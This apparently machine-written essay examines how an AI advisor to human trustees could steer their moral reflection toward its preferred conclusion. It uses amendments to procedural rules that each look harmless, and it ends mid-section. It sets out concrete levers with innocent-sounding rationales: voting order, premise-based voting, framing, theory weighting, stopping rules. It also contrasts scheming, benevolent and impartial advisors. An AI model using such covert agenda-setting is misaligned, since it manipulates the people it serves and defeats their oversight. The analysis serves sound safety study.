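# How an AI advisor could steer moral reflection by amending its rules, and how to guard against it

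## Moral reflection under rules that can be changed

A reflection procedure is a set of rules that one or more people use to work out what they value, and that they endorse before they know the result. For example, someone might resolve to read the best case for and against eating meat, wait a month, and then live by whatever view she holds. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed far larger procedures, some of them meant to settle what humanity as a whole should aim at. Some of these proposals give the participants an AI advisor more capable than they are, and some let people change the rules as they learn. If a procedure does both, the advisor might be able to lead people to a conclusion it prefers by proposing rule changes that each look harmless.

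### Environment, strategy and idealised values

Lukas Gloor's essay *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* is about what moral uncertainty could mean if there are no objective moral truths. Gloor splits a reflection procedure into two parts. The reflection environment is the set of options and helpers available to a person, and the reflection strategy is how she uses them.

His favourite environment is a retreat, perhaps a mansion by a lake, with a superintelligent AI advisor. The advisor knows the schools of philosophy, and its makers have programmed it, as far as possible, to favour no values of its own. It answers questions and sets up experiments in virtual reality. A visitor could learn what she would now value if she had come across the same authors in a different order, talk with simulated historical figures, or live for a while as someone born into a poorer family.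 At the end she gives the advisor a precise specification of her values, or hands that decision to a simulated copy of herself.

A person's strategy for reflection determines which questions she asks, which experiments she runs and when she stops. Gloor places strategies on a spectrum from conservative, where a person guards the convictions she already has, to open-minded, where she takes in as much as she can before forming any. Nobody can stay at the open-minded end indefinitely, because the procedure has to finish with an answer.

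Reflection produces the person's idealised values, meaning what she would value if she were "perfectly wise and informed". Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, used a similar idea, what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster". His simplest case is Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a fairly clear sense Fred wants box B. Moral questions are much harder, since Fred may not yet know how to ask them. Yudkowsky would have an AI work out where humanity's reflection leads, while Gloor's visitor reflects for herself, so she can approve or refuse a change of rules along the way.

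The main reason to endorse a procedure for moral reflection before knowing where it leads is that present opinions have a poor record. Gloor points to the many intelligent and otherwise decent people who failed to recognise moral catastrophes in their own time, and he expects better conditions for thinking to bring further surprises. He adds that deferring to reflection makes sense whether or not moral truths exist. If they do, a wiser version of oneself has the best chance of finding them, and if they don't, what that wiser version would value still matters to the person. Groups have another reason. People who disagree about the answer may still agree on a fair way to look for it, and this is much easier before they know whom it favours. Someone who waits for the result will approve only the procedures that support his existing views, so they can't correct him.

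Gloor does not think that idealised values are simply there to be discovered, though. Setting up the retreat already takes judgment calls, such as whom to invite and whether to enhance one's own mind, and a person might come out of two slightly different runs with different values, confident both times. He calls such values under-defined. How much an advisor could steer the outcome depends on how common they are. If every sensible procedure led to the same values, an advisor that meddled with the details could do little more than delay the result. Yudkowsky left open whether different acceptable starting points would all converge or settle into different endpoints, each stable by its own standards.

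### Why the rules should stay open

The main argument for letting people amend any such procedure is that its first draft will contain mistakes. Yudkowsky wrote that programmers do not have to get the first version exactly right, because its purpose is to find out what version people would want. It may then rewrite itself or give way to something else. He also warned that if every rule change requires compromise, people can remove that requirement only by compromising. He concluded that a first version should avoid one-way steps of this kind.

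In *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026), a speculative blog post on what advanced AI should aim at, Beren Millidge uses the example of a rocket to argue for rules that can be revised. Engineers couldn't get a rocket to Mars by setting only its initial thrust, because unpredictable turbulence would push it off course, so they measure and correct deviations in flight. Values fixed at the start would likewise have to be exactly right, while a procedure open to revision only has to be good enough for people to catch its errors.

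The comparison with a rocket is weakest for an AI advisor because, as Millidge says, a deceptive AI might tamper with its own sensors, which a rocket does not do. He sets that problem aside while he develops the analogy, but elsewhere in the post he counts the whole system as a failure if very persuasive AIs can "stage-manage" human moral discovery towards an arbitrary endpoint.

### Three levels of rules

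Ana, Ben and Chloe are trustees of a large bequest. They must decide whether it should help people living in poverty today, farm animals, or people who will live in later centuries. Ana leans towards the poor, Ben towards the animals and Chloe towards later generations. They agree to study each cause for ten hours, discuss what they have read, and then vote between two of the causes, followed by a vote between the winner and the third. They can change any rule if two of the three approve. An AI advisor, which has no vote, drafts the amendments because it can predict the effects of a rule better than they can.

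"The bequest should go to farm animals" is a moral claim, while "Study each cause for ten hours" is a rule for reaching moral claims. The amendment rule, "A rule changes if two of the three approve," governs how all the rules may change, including itself. A procedural amendment changes the study hours, the order of voting or the amendment rule. An argument that farm animals suffer more than most people suppose is not an amendment, even if it changes every vote, because it leaves the rules the same.

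The advisor is the proposer, since it decides which amendments to propose, in what order and in what words. Ana, Ben and Chloe are the ratifiers. If an amendment fails, the current rules stay in force. The rules they began with are the baseline, which remains the point of comparison however many amendments pass.

Millidge similarly distinguishes virtues that govern action, virtues that govern how a person revises her values, and virtues that govern changes to that process of revision. He asks for much stronger evidence before anyone changes the process, because the effects compound and are harder to undo. One could keep adding separate rules for changing the amendment rule, then rules for changing those. Constitutions usually stop this regress by letting the amendment rule apply to itself, unless it is entrenched, meaning that it can't be amended or can be amended only through a harder procedure.

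### Nomic, and whether an amendment rule can amend itself

The philosopher Peter Suber invented the game Nomic in 1982 to show a system of this sort at work, as he recounts in *A Game of Self-Amendment*. In Nomic, changing the rules is a move. On each turn a player proposes one rule change, everyone votes on it, and the player throws a die for points. The first player to reach 100 points wins. Suber made the scoring dull so that players would soon replace it. The full rules are in an appendix to his book *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990).

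The game opens with 29 rules, sixteen labeled "immutable" and thirteen "mutable". Players can make an immutable rule mutable by a unanimous vote, and then amend it like any other. Suber included even the rule that players must obey the rules, specifically so that players could amend it. Rule changes need a unanimous vote for the first two rounds of turns and a simple majority after that, unless the players have decided otherwise.

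One rule of Nomic awards the game to the first player who cannot complete a turn because the rules have made further play impossible. Suber notes that a player can therefore write a paradox into a proposal, get it passed if it "seems innocent enough" to the others, and win. The other players lose because of a rule they voted for, and the worry is that the advisor could get the trustees to do the same. But Nomic players take turns proposing rules and know that everyone else is playing to win, while the trustees have only one proposer and think of it as a helper. For two-player games, Suber suggests adding a "robot" player that votes but cannot propose, whereas the advisor proposes but cannot vote.

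Researchers have since had language models play games like this. In *NomicLaw* (2025), each model proposes a legal rule, defends it and votes, and earns points if its proposal is adopted. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents who share a fishery write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. When resources were plentiful, self-government raised the rate at which communities survived intact by 22.5 percentage points. When there was too little for everyone, the agents were able to write laws that would have saved the group, but voted them down. In both experiments the same agents propose and vote, so neither tests the trustees' arrangement.

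In *Self-Application*, Suber sets out a puzzle in legal theory about whether an amendment rule can amend itself. The Danish jurist Alf Ross argued that it cannot do so without contradiction. Suppose that under the old rule an amendment is valid if and only if three quarters of the states ratify it, and that the states use this rule to adopt a new one, under which an amendment is valid if and only if it wins a national referendum. The new rule's validity is deduced from the old rule and the fact of ratification, but this conclusion contradicts the old rule because each rule excludes the other's method of amendment. Even if the two rules are never in force together, the contradiction remains, because the new rule gets its authority from the old. Suber accepts the contradiction but denies that it matters in law. Forty-seven American states have amended their own amendment clauses, and no court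 has struck down such a change. He argues that a rule is law because people accept it as law, even if its derivation is logically contradictory.

Suber thinks that acceptance explains why rules bind people even better in games than in legal systems, because people choose whether to play. The same should hold for a reflection procedure that people join freely. Nothing in logic prevents the trustees from rewriting their amendment rule, and the new version binds them because they accepted it. How much that acceptance is worth depends on how they came to give it.

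### The argument

Writers on moral reflection have mostly touched on the danger in passing. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. The rules of a reflection procedure shape its conclusion even when nobody's opinions change.
2. The advisor prefers some conclusion and acts on that preference.
3. A series of amendments, each of them approved, can end in a result that nobody approved.
4. Ratifiers see the effects of an amendment less well than the advisor does.

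So a series of approved amendments can lead to the conclusion the advisor prefers. This is steering, which means that the conclusion depends on the advisor's preference even when the participants and the available reasons stay the same.

Designers would most like to make premise 2 false. *AI as IA* (2025) describes a proposal by the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu for a moral AI advisor that works from the user's own stated values and draws out what they imply. That design is sensible for many purposes, but the trustees want help revising their values, and their current values may be little help in deciding which rules of revision are best. The advisor therefore has to bring some standard of its own. Gloor concedes that even his neutral advisor must have some commitments about how to do philosophy, and he warns of subtle pressure from such assistants.

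Premise 2 also doesn't require the advisor to scheme. A consistent bias left over from training would be enough, provided the advisor's drafts follow it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that superintelligent advisors could differ greatly in character, with some inclined to confirm a user's worldview and others to challenge it. Such a bias may be hard to detect. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) lists how to tell genuine moral assistance from subtle manipulation among its open questions.

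Either premise 3 or premise 4 could lead to the conclusion without the other. To illustrate premise 3, suppose each trustee cares most that their favoured cause gets a thorough hearing. In the first amendment, the advisor proposes to cut three hours from the study of later generations and give one hour to poverty, one to farm animals, and one to a briefing that the advisor will write. Ana and Ben approve. The second amendment makes the same three-hour cut to the study of poverty, and the third makes it to the study of farm animals.

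| Hours of study | Poverty today | Farm animals | Later generations | Advisor's briefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| After the first amendment (Ana and Ben approve) | 11 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| After the second (Ben and Chloe approve) | 8 | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| After the third (Ana and Chloe approve) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 3 |

Every cause has lost an hour and the advisor has gained three. No trustee would have exchanged the baseline for these rules in a single step, so in that sense nobody approved the result. Yet the advisor hid nothing, and the trustees could have voted the same way even if they had known the whole plan from the start, because each amendment gives two of them an extra hour whatever happens to the other amendments. They would do better if they agreed to refuse all three, but at every vote two of them would have a reason to break the agreement.

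The example favors the argument in one respect, because it ends with something the advisor might well want. The argument requires that a proposer be able to find a series that ends at its own preferred conclusion, which is a much stronger requirement than being able to find one that ends badly for everyone else.

When the trustees cannot foresee an amendment's effects, as in premise 4, a single amendment is enough to steer their reflection. Suppose now that all three want every cause to get a fair hearing. The advisor proposes limiting the case for each cause to two pages, which saves time and treats the causes alike, and all three approve. Only the advisor knows that the case for later generations rests on a long chain of argument that makes no sense at that length, while the case for the poor can be made in two pages. The trustees would have refused the amendment if they had known this.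 The advisor does not need a series of amendments or a conflict among the trustees to exploit.

A safeguard that works against one route may therefore fail against the other. A full explanation of each amendment would have stopped the page limit but would not have changed the votes on study hours. Comparing the current rules with the baseline would have exposed the lost hours at once, but it would not have shown a trustee what effect the page limit had.

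## How a rule change alters a conclusion when no opinion changes

The two-page limit would work by changing what the trustees believe, because they would read a weaker case for later generations. Premise 1 is the stronger claim that changing the rules can change the conclusion even if everyone's opinions stay the same. The rules that can do this are quite ordinary, and someone indifferent to the result could have an honest reason to amend them.

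### Voting on the verdict or on the reasons

Suppose the trustees have to decide whether the bequest must protect farmed insects. They agree that it must if two claims are true: insects suffer, and if they suffer, the trustees have a duty to protect them. They also agree that nothing else would justify the expense. Ana accepts both claims. Ben thinks insects suffer but denies that this creates a duty. Chloe accepts that suffering would create a duty but denies that insects suffer.

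| | Insects suffer | If they suffer, we must protect them | We must protect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Chloe | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes, 2 to 1 | yes, 2 to 1 | no, 1 to 2 |

If the trustees vote on the verdict, protection loses 2 to 1. The advisor proposes that they instead vote on the two claims and accept whatever conclusion follows from them. Both claims pass 2 to 1, so the trustees must protect insects.

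There is a good case for this amendment. Trustees who vote only on verdicts have no agreed reasons to give anyone who asks. Here, a critic could also point out that the rejected verdict follows from claims that each have majority support among the trustees. List and Pettit (2002) note in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that committees, parties and governments often have to justify their decisions by general principles.

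Legal scholars were the first to notice that a court's verdict can depend on whether its judges vote on the outcome or on each issue, even if no judge changes their mind. Kornhauser and Sager (1993) call this the "doctrinal paradox" in *The One and the Many*, which discusses appeal courts where several judges must decide several issues. In a standard example, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only that the contract was valid, and the third accepts only that he broke it. The defendant wins 2–1 if the judges vote on liability, but loses if they vote on the two issues, because each has a 2–1 majority. List and Pettit renamed the problem the "discursive dilemma" because it can affect any group that reasons its way to a decision.

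They also give a more extreme case, in which three employees are considering whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. All three think they should if the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each claim has two supporters, so a vote on the claims commits the group to a sacrifice that no member wants.

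Kornhauser and Sager argue that neither method is always better. They recommend a "metavote", in which the judges discuss the case and then vote on how to decide it. For the trustees, this would be a vote on a procedural amendment, and the result would depend on what they could foresee. Ben and Chloe both oppose protecting insects, so they would reject the amendment if they knew its effect and cared only about that. The advisor has a better chance of getting the amendment passed if it proposes it before anyone has mentioned insects.

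Ben could also undo the amendment's effect afterwards by voting, insincerely, that insects don't suffer, which would make the first claim fail. So the new rule forces the result only on people who vote honestly, though hopefully people who join a procedure for moral reflection will do so.

### The order of the questions

The trustees' three majority judgments can't all stand, so they must overrule one, and the order in which they vote can be enough to determine which. List (2004) studies the general case in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*. In his model, a person or group starts out inclined to accept or reject each of several connected propositions, and considers them one at a time. If the propositions already accepted settle the next one, the agent accepts what follows from them, whatever its inclination. Otherwise it follows its inclination. Courts that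 respect precedent behave roughly like this, and so do governments that would do themselves too much damage by breaking a promise.

Under this rule the trustees always overrule the judgment they come to last. If they start with the two claims, they end up protecting insects. If they first refuse protection and then agree that insects suffer, they have to deny the duty. If they refuse protection and then accept the duty, they have to conclude that insects don't suffer. The first two orders are defensible, but the third looks unreasonable because the trustees would be settling a factual question about insects based on what they are willing to do for them.

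List gives an example with three ministers who all oppose a tax rise. For each of education, health and defence, two of the three favour more spending, and they all agree that the government can't increase all three budgets without raising taxes. If the ministers vote on taxes first, they rule out a rise, approve more money for education and health, and then have to refuse it for defence. If they vote on taxes last, they approve all three increases and then have to accept the tax rise they all oppose. Someone who wanted more defence spending could propose the second order by arguing that a government should decide what it needs before it decides how to pay for it.

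List proves that order can reverse the verdict on a proposition if and only if the agent's inclinations conflict over it, meaning that some of them together imply the proposition and others imply its negation. Order therefore can't change the conclusions of a perfectly consistent person, but it can change those of a group whose members are all perfectly consistent, as both examples show. Changing the voting rule doesn't solve the problem. Under any rule that treats all members and all propositions alike, allows members any consistent set of views, and always produces a decision on everything, order matters for some combinations of views.

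Each way of avoiding this has a drawback. If the group accepts only what all its members accept, order makes no difference, but every contested question stays undecided. A large enough supermajority prevents outright reversals, but for three connected propositions it has to exceed two thirds, which for three trustees again means everyone. Simple majority voting is safe if the members can stand in a single line so that, on every proposition, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. The trustees can't do this over insects, because each of them is alone on one of the three propositions and would have to stand at an end of the line, but only two of them can.

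To exploit any of this, whoever sets the agenda needs to know the members' views and work out where each order leads. List therefore says that the agenda-setter's power depends on having enough information and computing power. These requirements are a serious obstacle for a committee chair, but probably a much smaller one for an advisor that has spent months talking to three trustees.

### Order effects in one person's judgment

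The same problem can arise for a single person. One of List's examples is a man who thinks young people should be free to plan their own lives, and that this rules out compulsory national service. He also thinks national service reduces youth crime, and that this would justify making it compulsory. He rejects compulsory service if he starts from freedom and accepts it if he starts from crime, and his reasoning is valid both times. Gold and List (2004) use the same model in *Framing as Path Dependence* to explain why people's choices change with the way a problem is presented.

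The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman investigated how often people's moral views conflict like this by studying professional philosophers, who might be expected to have more consistent views than most people. In their first study, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they found that the order of hypothetical cases affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. They then ran a larger experiment, reported in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, to test whether expertise or reflection would reduce the effect.

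The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each read two versions of the trolley problem, in random order, and rated the action in each on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. One was Switch, in which someone saves five people from a runaway boxcar by diverting it onto a track where it kills one person. The other was either Push, in which he pushes a man into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which he drops someone into its path through a trapdoor. Half the participants were also told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

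Of those who saw Switch first, 24% rated Switch and Push the same, compared with 45% of those who saw Push first. For Switch and Drop, the figures were 46% and 70%. People who have just condemned pushing the man tend to condemn the switch as well, while people who have just approved of the switch don't go on to approve of the push. The instructions to reflect roughly doubled the time people took, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that the instructions, familiarity with the problem or a previously stable opinion about it reduced the order effect. Among philosophy professors who specialise in ethics, 26% rated the two cases the same in one order and 56% in the other.

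A vote can magnify a difference of this size. If three such specialists answered independently and decided by majority, they would treat the cases alike about 17% of the time in the first order and about 59% in the second. An advisor could steer them toward treating the cases alike by suggesting that they start with the case people feel surest about, which sounds like good practice.

The evidence is weaker on whether order changes the general principles that people accept, which matters more for a procedure meant to settle what someone values. The principle tested was the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) reports that in the first study, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they had seen Switch first, compared with 46%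 if they had seen Push first. When the researchers arranged two pairs of cases to influence philosophers in the same direction, the figures were 70% and 28%. But the larger experiment did not reproduce the effect, with 59% endorsing the doctrine in one order and 62% in the other. Schwitzgebel and Cushman note that too few of its participants were in conditions close to the original for a fair comparison.

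They did find that the choice of cases affected philosophers' answers about a different principle. Of those who had read Drop, 32% said that harming someone face to face is morally better than harming him impersonally, compared with 22% of those who had read Push.

Wording had a larger effect than order. In another part of the experiment, participants chose between a guarantee of saving a quarter of the people threatened by a disaster and a one-in-four chance of saving everyone (for some participants, the fraction was a third). Among philosophers, 79% took the gamble when the options described how many people would die, compared with 32% when they described how many would be saved.

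These were short questionnaires about imaginary emergencies, whereas the trustees have months to return to their first answers. Going back over both cases might well shrink the effect, but it would be unwise to count on this, since neither expertise nor the delay made a measurable difference. That surprised Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who say they are still inclined to think that some level of expertise would protect people.

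### Weighing moral theories

Someone who is unsure which moral theory is right needs a rule for acting on that uncertainty. Suppose Ana has a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.4 in a theory on which the bequest should go to the poor (option A). She has credences of 0.35 and 0.25 in two theories on which it should go to later generations (option B). The simplest rule, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory, is to follow the most likely theory, so Ana would choose A.

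The advisor could fairly object that Ana shouldn't ignore the other theories, since by her own estimate her favourite is more likely to be false than true. MacAskill and Ord (2018) argue in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* that she should weigh all the theories when she can. For each theory, she would multiply the better option's advantage by her credence in the theory, then add up the results for each option. Say that A is better by 4 units on the first theory, while B is better by 8 units on each of the other two. Then A scores 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, and B scores 0.35 × 8 + 0.25 × 8 = 4.8. Ana now chooses B, although her credences and her understanding of the theories haven't changed. Weighing would still favour A if A were better by more than 12 units on the first theory.

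Even if Ana keeps the original rule, the advisor can still change her conclusion. If her favourite theory comes in two versions, the advisor can suggest that she count them separately, at 0.2 each. The theory at 0.35 is then her most likely one, so she chooses B.

Weighing moral theories against each other is difficult because it requires a common unit. If utilitarianism permits killing one person to save fifty and a theory of rights forbids it, there is no obvious way to tell whether more is at stake under one theory than the other. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) has one chapter on such comparisons and another on variance voting, which gives every theory the same spread of values before weighing them.

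Suppose Ben has a credence of 0.4 in a theory on which A is better by 100 units, and 0.6 in a theory on which B is better by 20. At face value, these numbers favour A by 0.4 × 100 = 40 to 0.6 × 20 = 12. The advisor then proposes setting the distance between the best and worst options to 100 units on every theory, so that no theory counts for more just because its numbers are bigger. The same credences now favour B by 0.6 × 100 = 60 to 0.4 × 100 = 40. With only two options, equalising the variance would give the same result. Given his credences, Ben should choose A if the first theory's stakes are more than one and a half times the second's, and B if they are less, so his verdict depends on the exchange rate between the theories' units.

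Once the ranges are equal, the advisor can reverse the verdict again just by suggesting that the trustees consider another option, even one that nobody would choose. An option C that is exactly as good as B on the first theory and 200 units worse than B on the second would do this. It widens the second theory's range from 20 units to 200, so that theory's preference for B over A shrinks to a tenth of the range. A then beats B by 0.4 × 100 = 40 to 0.6 × 10 = 6.

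An advisor could cite serious philosophy for several of these changes. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, shows that following the most likely theory can lead a person to make a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory they find at all credible. He argues that the same problem affects variance normalisation and other methods that avoid comparing stakes between theories. The paper therefore provides arguments against both the rule Ana started with and the equalising that the advisor proposed to Ben.

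### When to stop, who takes part, and who must prove what

If opinions are still changing, the timing of the final vote can change the result. Suppose a monthly poll of the trustees shows farm animals leading for the first three months and later generations leading for the next six. If the rule is to stop once the same cause has led for three months in a row, the bequest goes to farm animals. If the rule requires six months, it goes to later generations. The trustees' opinions change in the same way under both rules. A longer test guards against haste, while a shorter one saves time, and Gloor argues in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* that there is no ideal moment to stop exploring and start forming convictions. So the trustees can't reject an amendment on the ground that their current stopping time is the right one.

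Gloor also warns that reflecting alone for years could distort a person's values. But when people reflect in a group that votes, new members can change the conclusion without persuading anyone. If two people who agree with Ana join the trustees, protection for insects passes 3 to 2 in a direct vote on the verdict.

The burden of proof may be the easiest rule to amend, because caution is a natural reason to change it. At present, the trustees protect insects only if a majority wants to. The advisor could propose that, wherever serious suffering is possible, they should provide protection unless they all agree it is unnecessary. Ana's vote alone would then be enough to protect insects. The need for a default also limits how much requiring unanimity can help with the order of questions. If the trustees decide only what they all agree on, the default, which somebody has to choose, settles everything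 else.

### Which conclusions would survive

A sceptic could reply that an advisor could shift only shaky conclusions, because a sound moral conclusion should come out the same under any reasonable rule. This is right for many conclusions. Nearly everyone accepts both that it is wrong to torture people for fun and the reasons why, so it makes no difference whether they vote on the verdict or the reasons, or in what order. If an act is wrong according to every theory a person takes seriously, changing the theories' weights or units won't change the verdict, at least when he faces a single choice. Gustafsson's objection concerns series of choices.

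The trolley experiments partly fit this pattern. Participants judged Push more harshly than Switch, and the order of the cases moved Push's average rating by only 0.3 points, compared with a full point for Switch.

But a change of rule can overturn a verdict even when everyone agrees on it. All three employees opposed the pay sacrifice and all three ministers opposed the tax rise, yet in each case a reasonable rule led the group to the opposite result. Only conclusions where people also agree on the reasons are safe, and there are far fewer of those.

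Population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, is about as far from that class as a subject can be. Many people are inclined to accept all four of these claims:

1. Adding people whose lives are worth living, without affecting anyone else, does not make the world worse.
2. If two populations are the same size, the one with more wellbeing in total, shared equally, is better.
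3. Comparisons carry over: if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is no worse than a third, then the first is better than the third.
4. An enormous population whose lives are barely worth living is not better than a smaller one whose members are all very happy.

The philosopher Derek Parfit showed that claims like these conflict. If we add people whose lives are worth living but less good to the very happy population, the result is no worse according to the first claim. If we then share wellbeing equally, at a level that raises the total but is lower than the original people enjoyed, the second claim implies that this is an improvement, and the third implies that it is better than the starting point. If we repeat these steps often enough, we must conclude that the enormous population is best, which contradicts the fourth claim.

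List's theorem applies to this kind of conflict. Someone who accepts the general principles first and keeps her earlier commitments will have to accept the enormous population. If she starts with the fourth claim, she will have to give up one of the principles. A careful thinker would notice the conflict and reconsider all four claims, but noticing it doesn't settle which one to abandon, and any rule for choosing could also be amended.

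The choice of units also matters unusually much here. Far more may be at stake in the long-term future under a theory that counts the wellbeing of everyone who might ever live than under one that counts only people who will exist anyway, so equalising the ranges could easily reverse a verdict. These questions affect how much of the bequest should go to Chloe's cause. Gloor thinks that in population ethics there are several equally defensible ways to spell out what doing good impartially means. If so, the trustees' values may be under-defined here, which raises the question of whether an advisor can steer an answer that was never fixed.

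Someone could propose each of these changes in good faith:

| Rule and change | Innocent reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the reasons instead of the verdict | The group can then justify its decisions | Protection for insects, which failed 1 to 2, passes |
| Vote on taxes last instead of first | Decide what is needed before deciding how to pay | Ministers accept a tax rise they all oppose |
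| Present Push before Switch | Begin with the case people feel surest about | The share rating the two alike rises from 24% to 45% |
| Describe deaths instead of lives saved | State the losses plainly | The share of philosophers who gamble rises from 32% to 79% |
| Weigh all theories instead of following the likeliest | A theory with a credence of 0.4 is probably false | Ana switches from A to B |
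| Equalise the theories' ranges | No theory should win by using bigger numbers | Ben switches from A to B |
| Add an option | Consider more alternatives | Ben switches back to A |
| Stop after six stable months instead of three | Avoid haste | The bequest goes to later generations instead of farm animals |
| Admit two more trustees | Hear more points of view | Protection for insects passes 3 to 2 |
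| Protect unless all agree it is unnecessary | Be careful where suffering is possible | One vote is enough to protect insects |

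## What separates steering from good advice

An honest advisor could propose any of those ten changes, so the trustees can't tell from an amendment alone whether the advisor is steering them. They would also need to know what it would have proposed if it had been aiming for a different result.

### The definition

Suppose the trustees' reflection is run twice, and the only difference is which conclusion the advisor prefers. Ana, Ben and Chloe start both times with the same opinions and baseline rules, and the advisor is equally knowledgeable and capable. The available reasons, meaning all the facts and arguments that anyone taking part could truthfully put to the trustees, are also the same. If the trustees reach different conclusions because the advisor's preference changed, the advisor is steering them.

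Chance plays a part in any long discussion, so steering is usually a matter of degree. Suppose the bequest goes to farm animals 70% of the time with an advisor that prefers animals, and 30% of the time with an otherwise identical advisor that prefers later generations. The advisor's preference shifts the result by 40 percentage points. If the figure is 50% with both advisors, the advisor isn't steering, even though nobody can predict the result.

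The definition holds fixed the reasons available to the trustees, rather than the reasons they hear, because an advisor can steer by choosing what to mention. It could tell them only true things and still steer them, for example by describing conditions on farms at length and never bringing up the strongest case for later generations.

An advisor prefers a conclusion, in this sense, if its proposals tend to favour that conclusion whichever amendments are available. It can do this without feelings or a plan. Suppose the trustees reject the two-page limit, which would have hurt the case for later generations. An advisor that only favours short documents will let the matter drop, but one that prefers less money for later generations will look for another amendment with the same effect, perhaps an earlier final vote.

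### Persuasion, deception and flattery

Suppose the advisor convinces Ben that if insects suffer, the trustees do have a duty to protect them. It has persuaded him on the merits if it would have given him the same argument, and the same replies to it, whatever it wanted him to conclude. If it would have withheld the argument had it preferred the other verdict, it is steering him, even if the argument is sound. Barristers routinely select arguments to suit the verdict they want, but a court hears a barrister for each side, while the trustees have only one advisor.

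Deception means causing someone to believe something false. An advisor can steer without deceiving anyone. With the cuts to study hours, for example, each trustee could have known the whole plan. An advisor can also deceive without steering, for instance by covering up a mistake that doesn't affect the bequest.

A flatterer tells the trustees what they already want to hear. If it doesn't care where the money goes, it isn't steering them. Their conclusion will depend too much on their first opinions and too little on the reasons, which defeats the purpose of reflecting, but the advisor doesn't control the result. An advisor that does care could use flattery to steer them, by praising the judgment of whichever trustee's vote it needs.

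### An advisor with habits but no goal

An advisor is harder to classify when it has no particular aim but its way of working still tilts the result. The supposedly neutral advisor in Gloor's retreat might be an example. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* notes that free parameters in the advisor's reasoning will affect both its guidance and its wording. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) raises a similar doubt about "Socratic" AI advisors, which are supposed to improve how people deliberate without pushing any values. He asks what would determine which questions and objections such an advisor raised.

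These tilts can be large, as the choice between counting deaths and counting lives saved showed. An advisor might favour one wording purely out of habit. By the definition above, this is unintended bias rather than steering, because the advisor has no preference to vary.

Whether an advisor's bias comes from habit or from a preference for some conclusion matters more over a series of amendments than in a single decision, where an accidental bias is just as bad as a deliberate one. Several habits will push towards the same conclusion only by coincidence, whereas an advisor with a preference can make each amendment build on the last. Habits are also easier to correct. Once the trustees notice that the advisor always describes outcomes by the number of deaths, they can ask for the number of survivors too, and an advisor acting from habit has no reason to compensate somewhere else.

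A consistent bias left over from training still counts as a preference, even if the advisor would sincerely deny having it. The advisor's beliefs about itself make no difference to the trustees.

### An honest advisor that proposes what a schemer would

Suppose insects deserve protection and the advisor knows this. It proposes that the trustees vote on the reasons instead of the verdict, which reverses their decision. Three kinds of advisor might make this proposal. An impartial advisor would do so because it thinks groups should be able to justify their decisions. A benevolent advisor would do so because it knows the right answer and wants the trustees to reach it. A scheming advisor would do so because it wants insects protected whether or not they deserve it.

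| Advisor | If it preferred the opposite verdict | If insects didn't deserve protection |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | Makes the same proposal | Makes the same proposal |
| Benevolent | Proposes something else | Proposes something else |
| Scheming | Proposes something else | Makes the same proposal |

By the definition, both the benevolent advisor and the scheming one are steering. The benevolent advisor led the trustees to the truth, but only because its preference happened to be right, and they would have followed it just as readily if it had been wrong. Someone might still welcome its influence because, as the second column shows, its preference depends on the right answer, while the schemer's doesn't. The trustees see the same amendment in all three cases, so they can't use either column without another way to find out how the advisor would behave.

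An advisor that foresees how each rule will affect the verdict can't forget what it foresees, but it can propose only the amendments it would still propose if their effect on the verdict were reversed. It can make its case about insects separately, as an argument for the trustees to weigh.

People can reasonably judge a method by whether it gets the right answers if they already know those answers. Engineers check a new thermometer against known temperatures. Similarly, the trustees should reject a proposed rule if it would have led them to approve of slavery, because all three already know that slavery is wrong. But when only the advisor knows the answer, judging the rules by the answers they produce means taking the advisor's word for the conclusion.

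### An advisor that declares its preference

Suppose the advisor tells the trustees at the start that it would like the money to go to farm animals. This is better than keeping quiet, because the trustees can then read its drafts more critically or look for a second advisor that leans the other way. If they allow for its preference so well that the preference no longer affects the result, the advisor isn't steering them.

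They will often find this difficult. They can know that the advisor favours animals without knowing that a two-page limit hurts the case for later generations, so they can't tell how much bias to allow for. They might overcorrect and reject a good amendment because the advisor proposed it. Declaring a preference also would not have prevented the cuts to study hours, which didn't depend on anyone's ignorance.

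### An advisor that borrows the user's preference

An advisor that works only from the user's stated values, like Giubilini and Savulescu's, can't do much to help her revise them. Lang describes a more flexible advisor, which builds a model of the user as she is and another of the person she would like to be. It then gives whatever advice it predicts will do most to close the gap. This seems to make premise 2 false, since changing the advisor's preference would mean changing the user.

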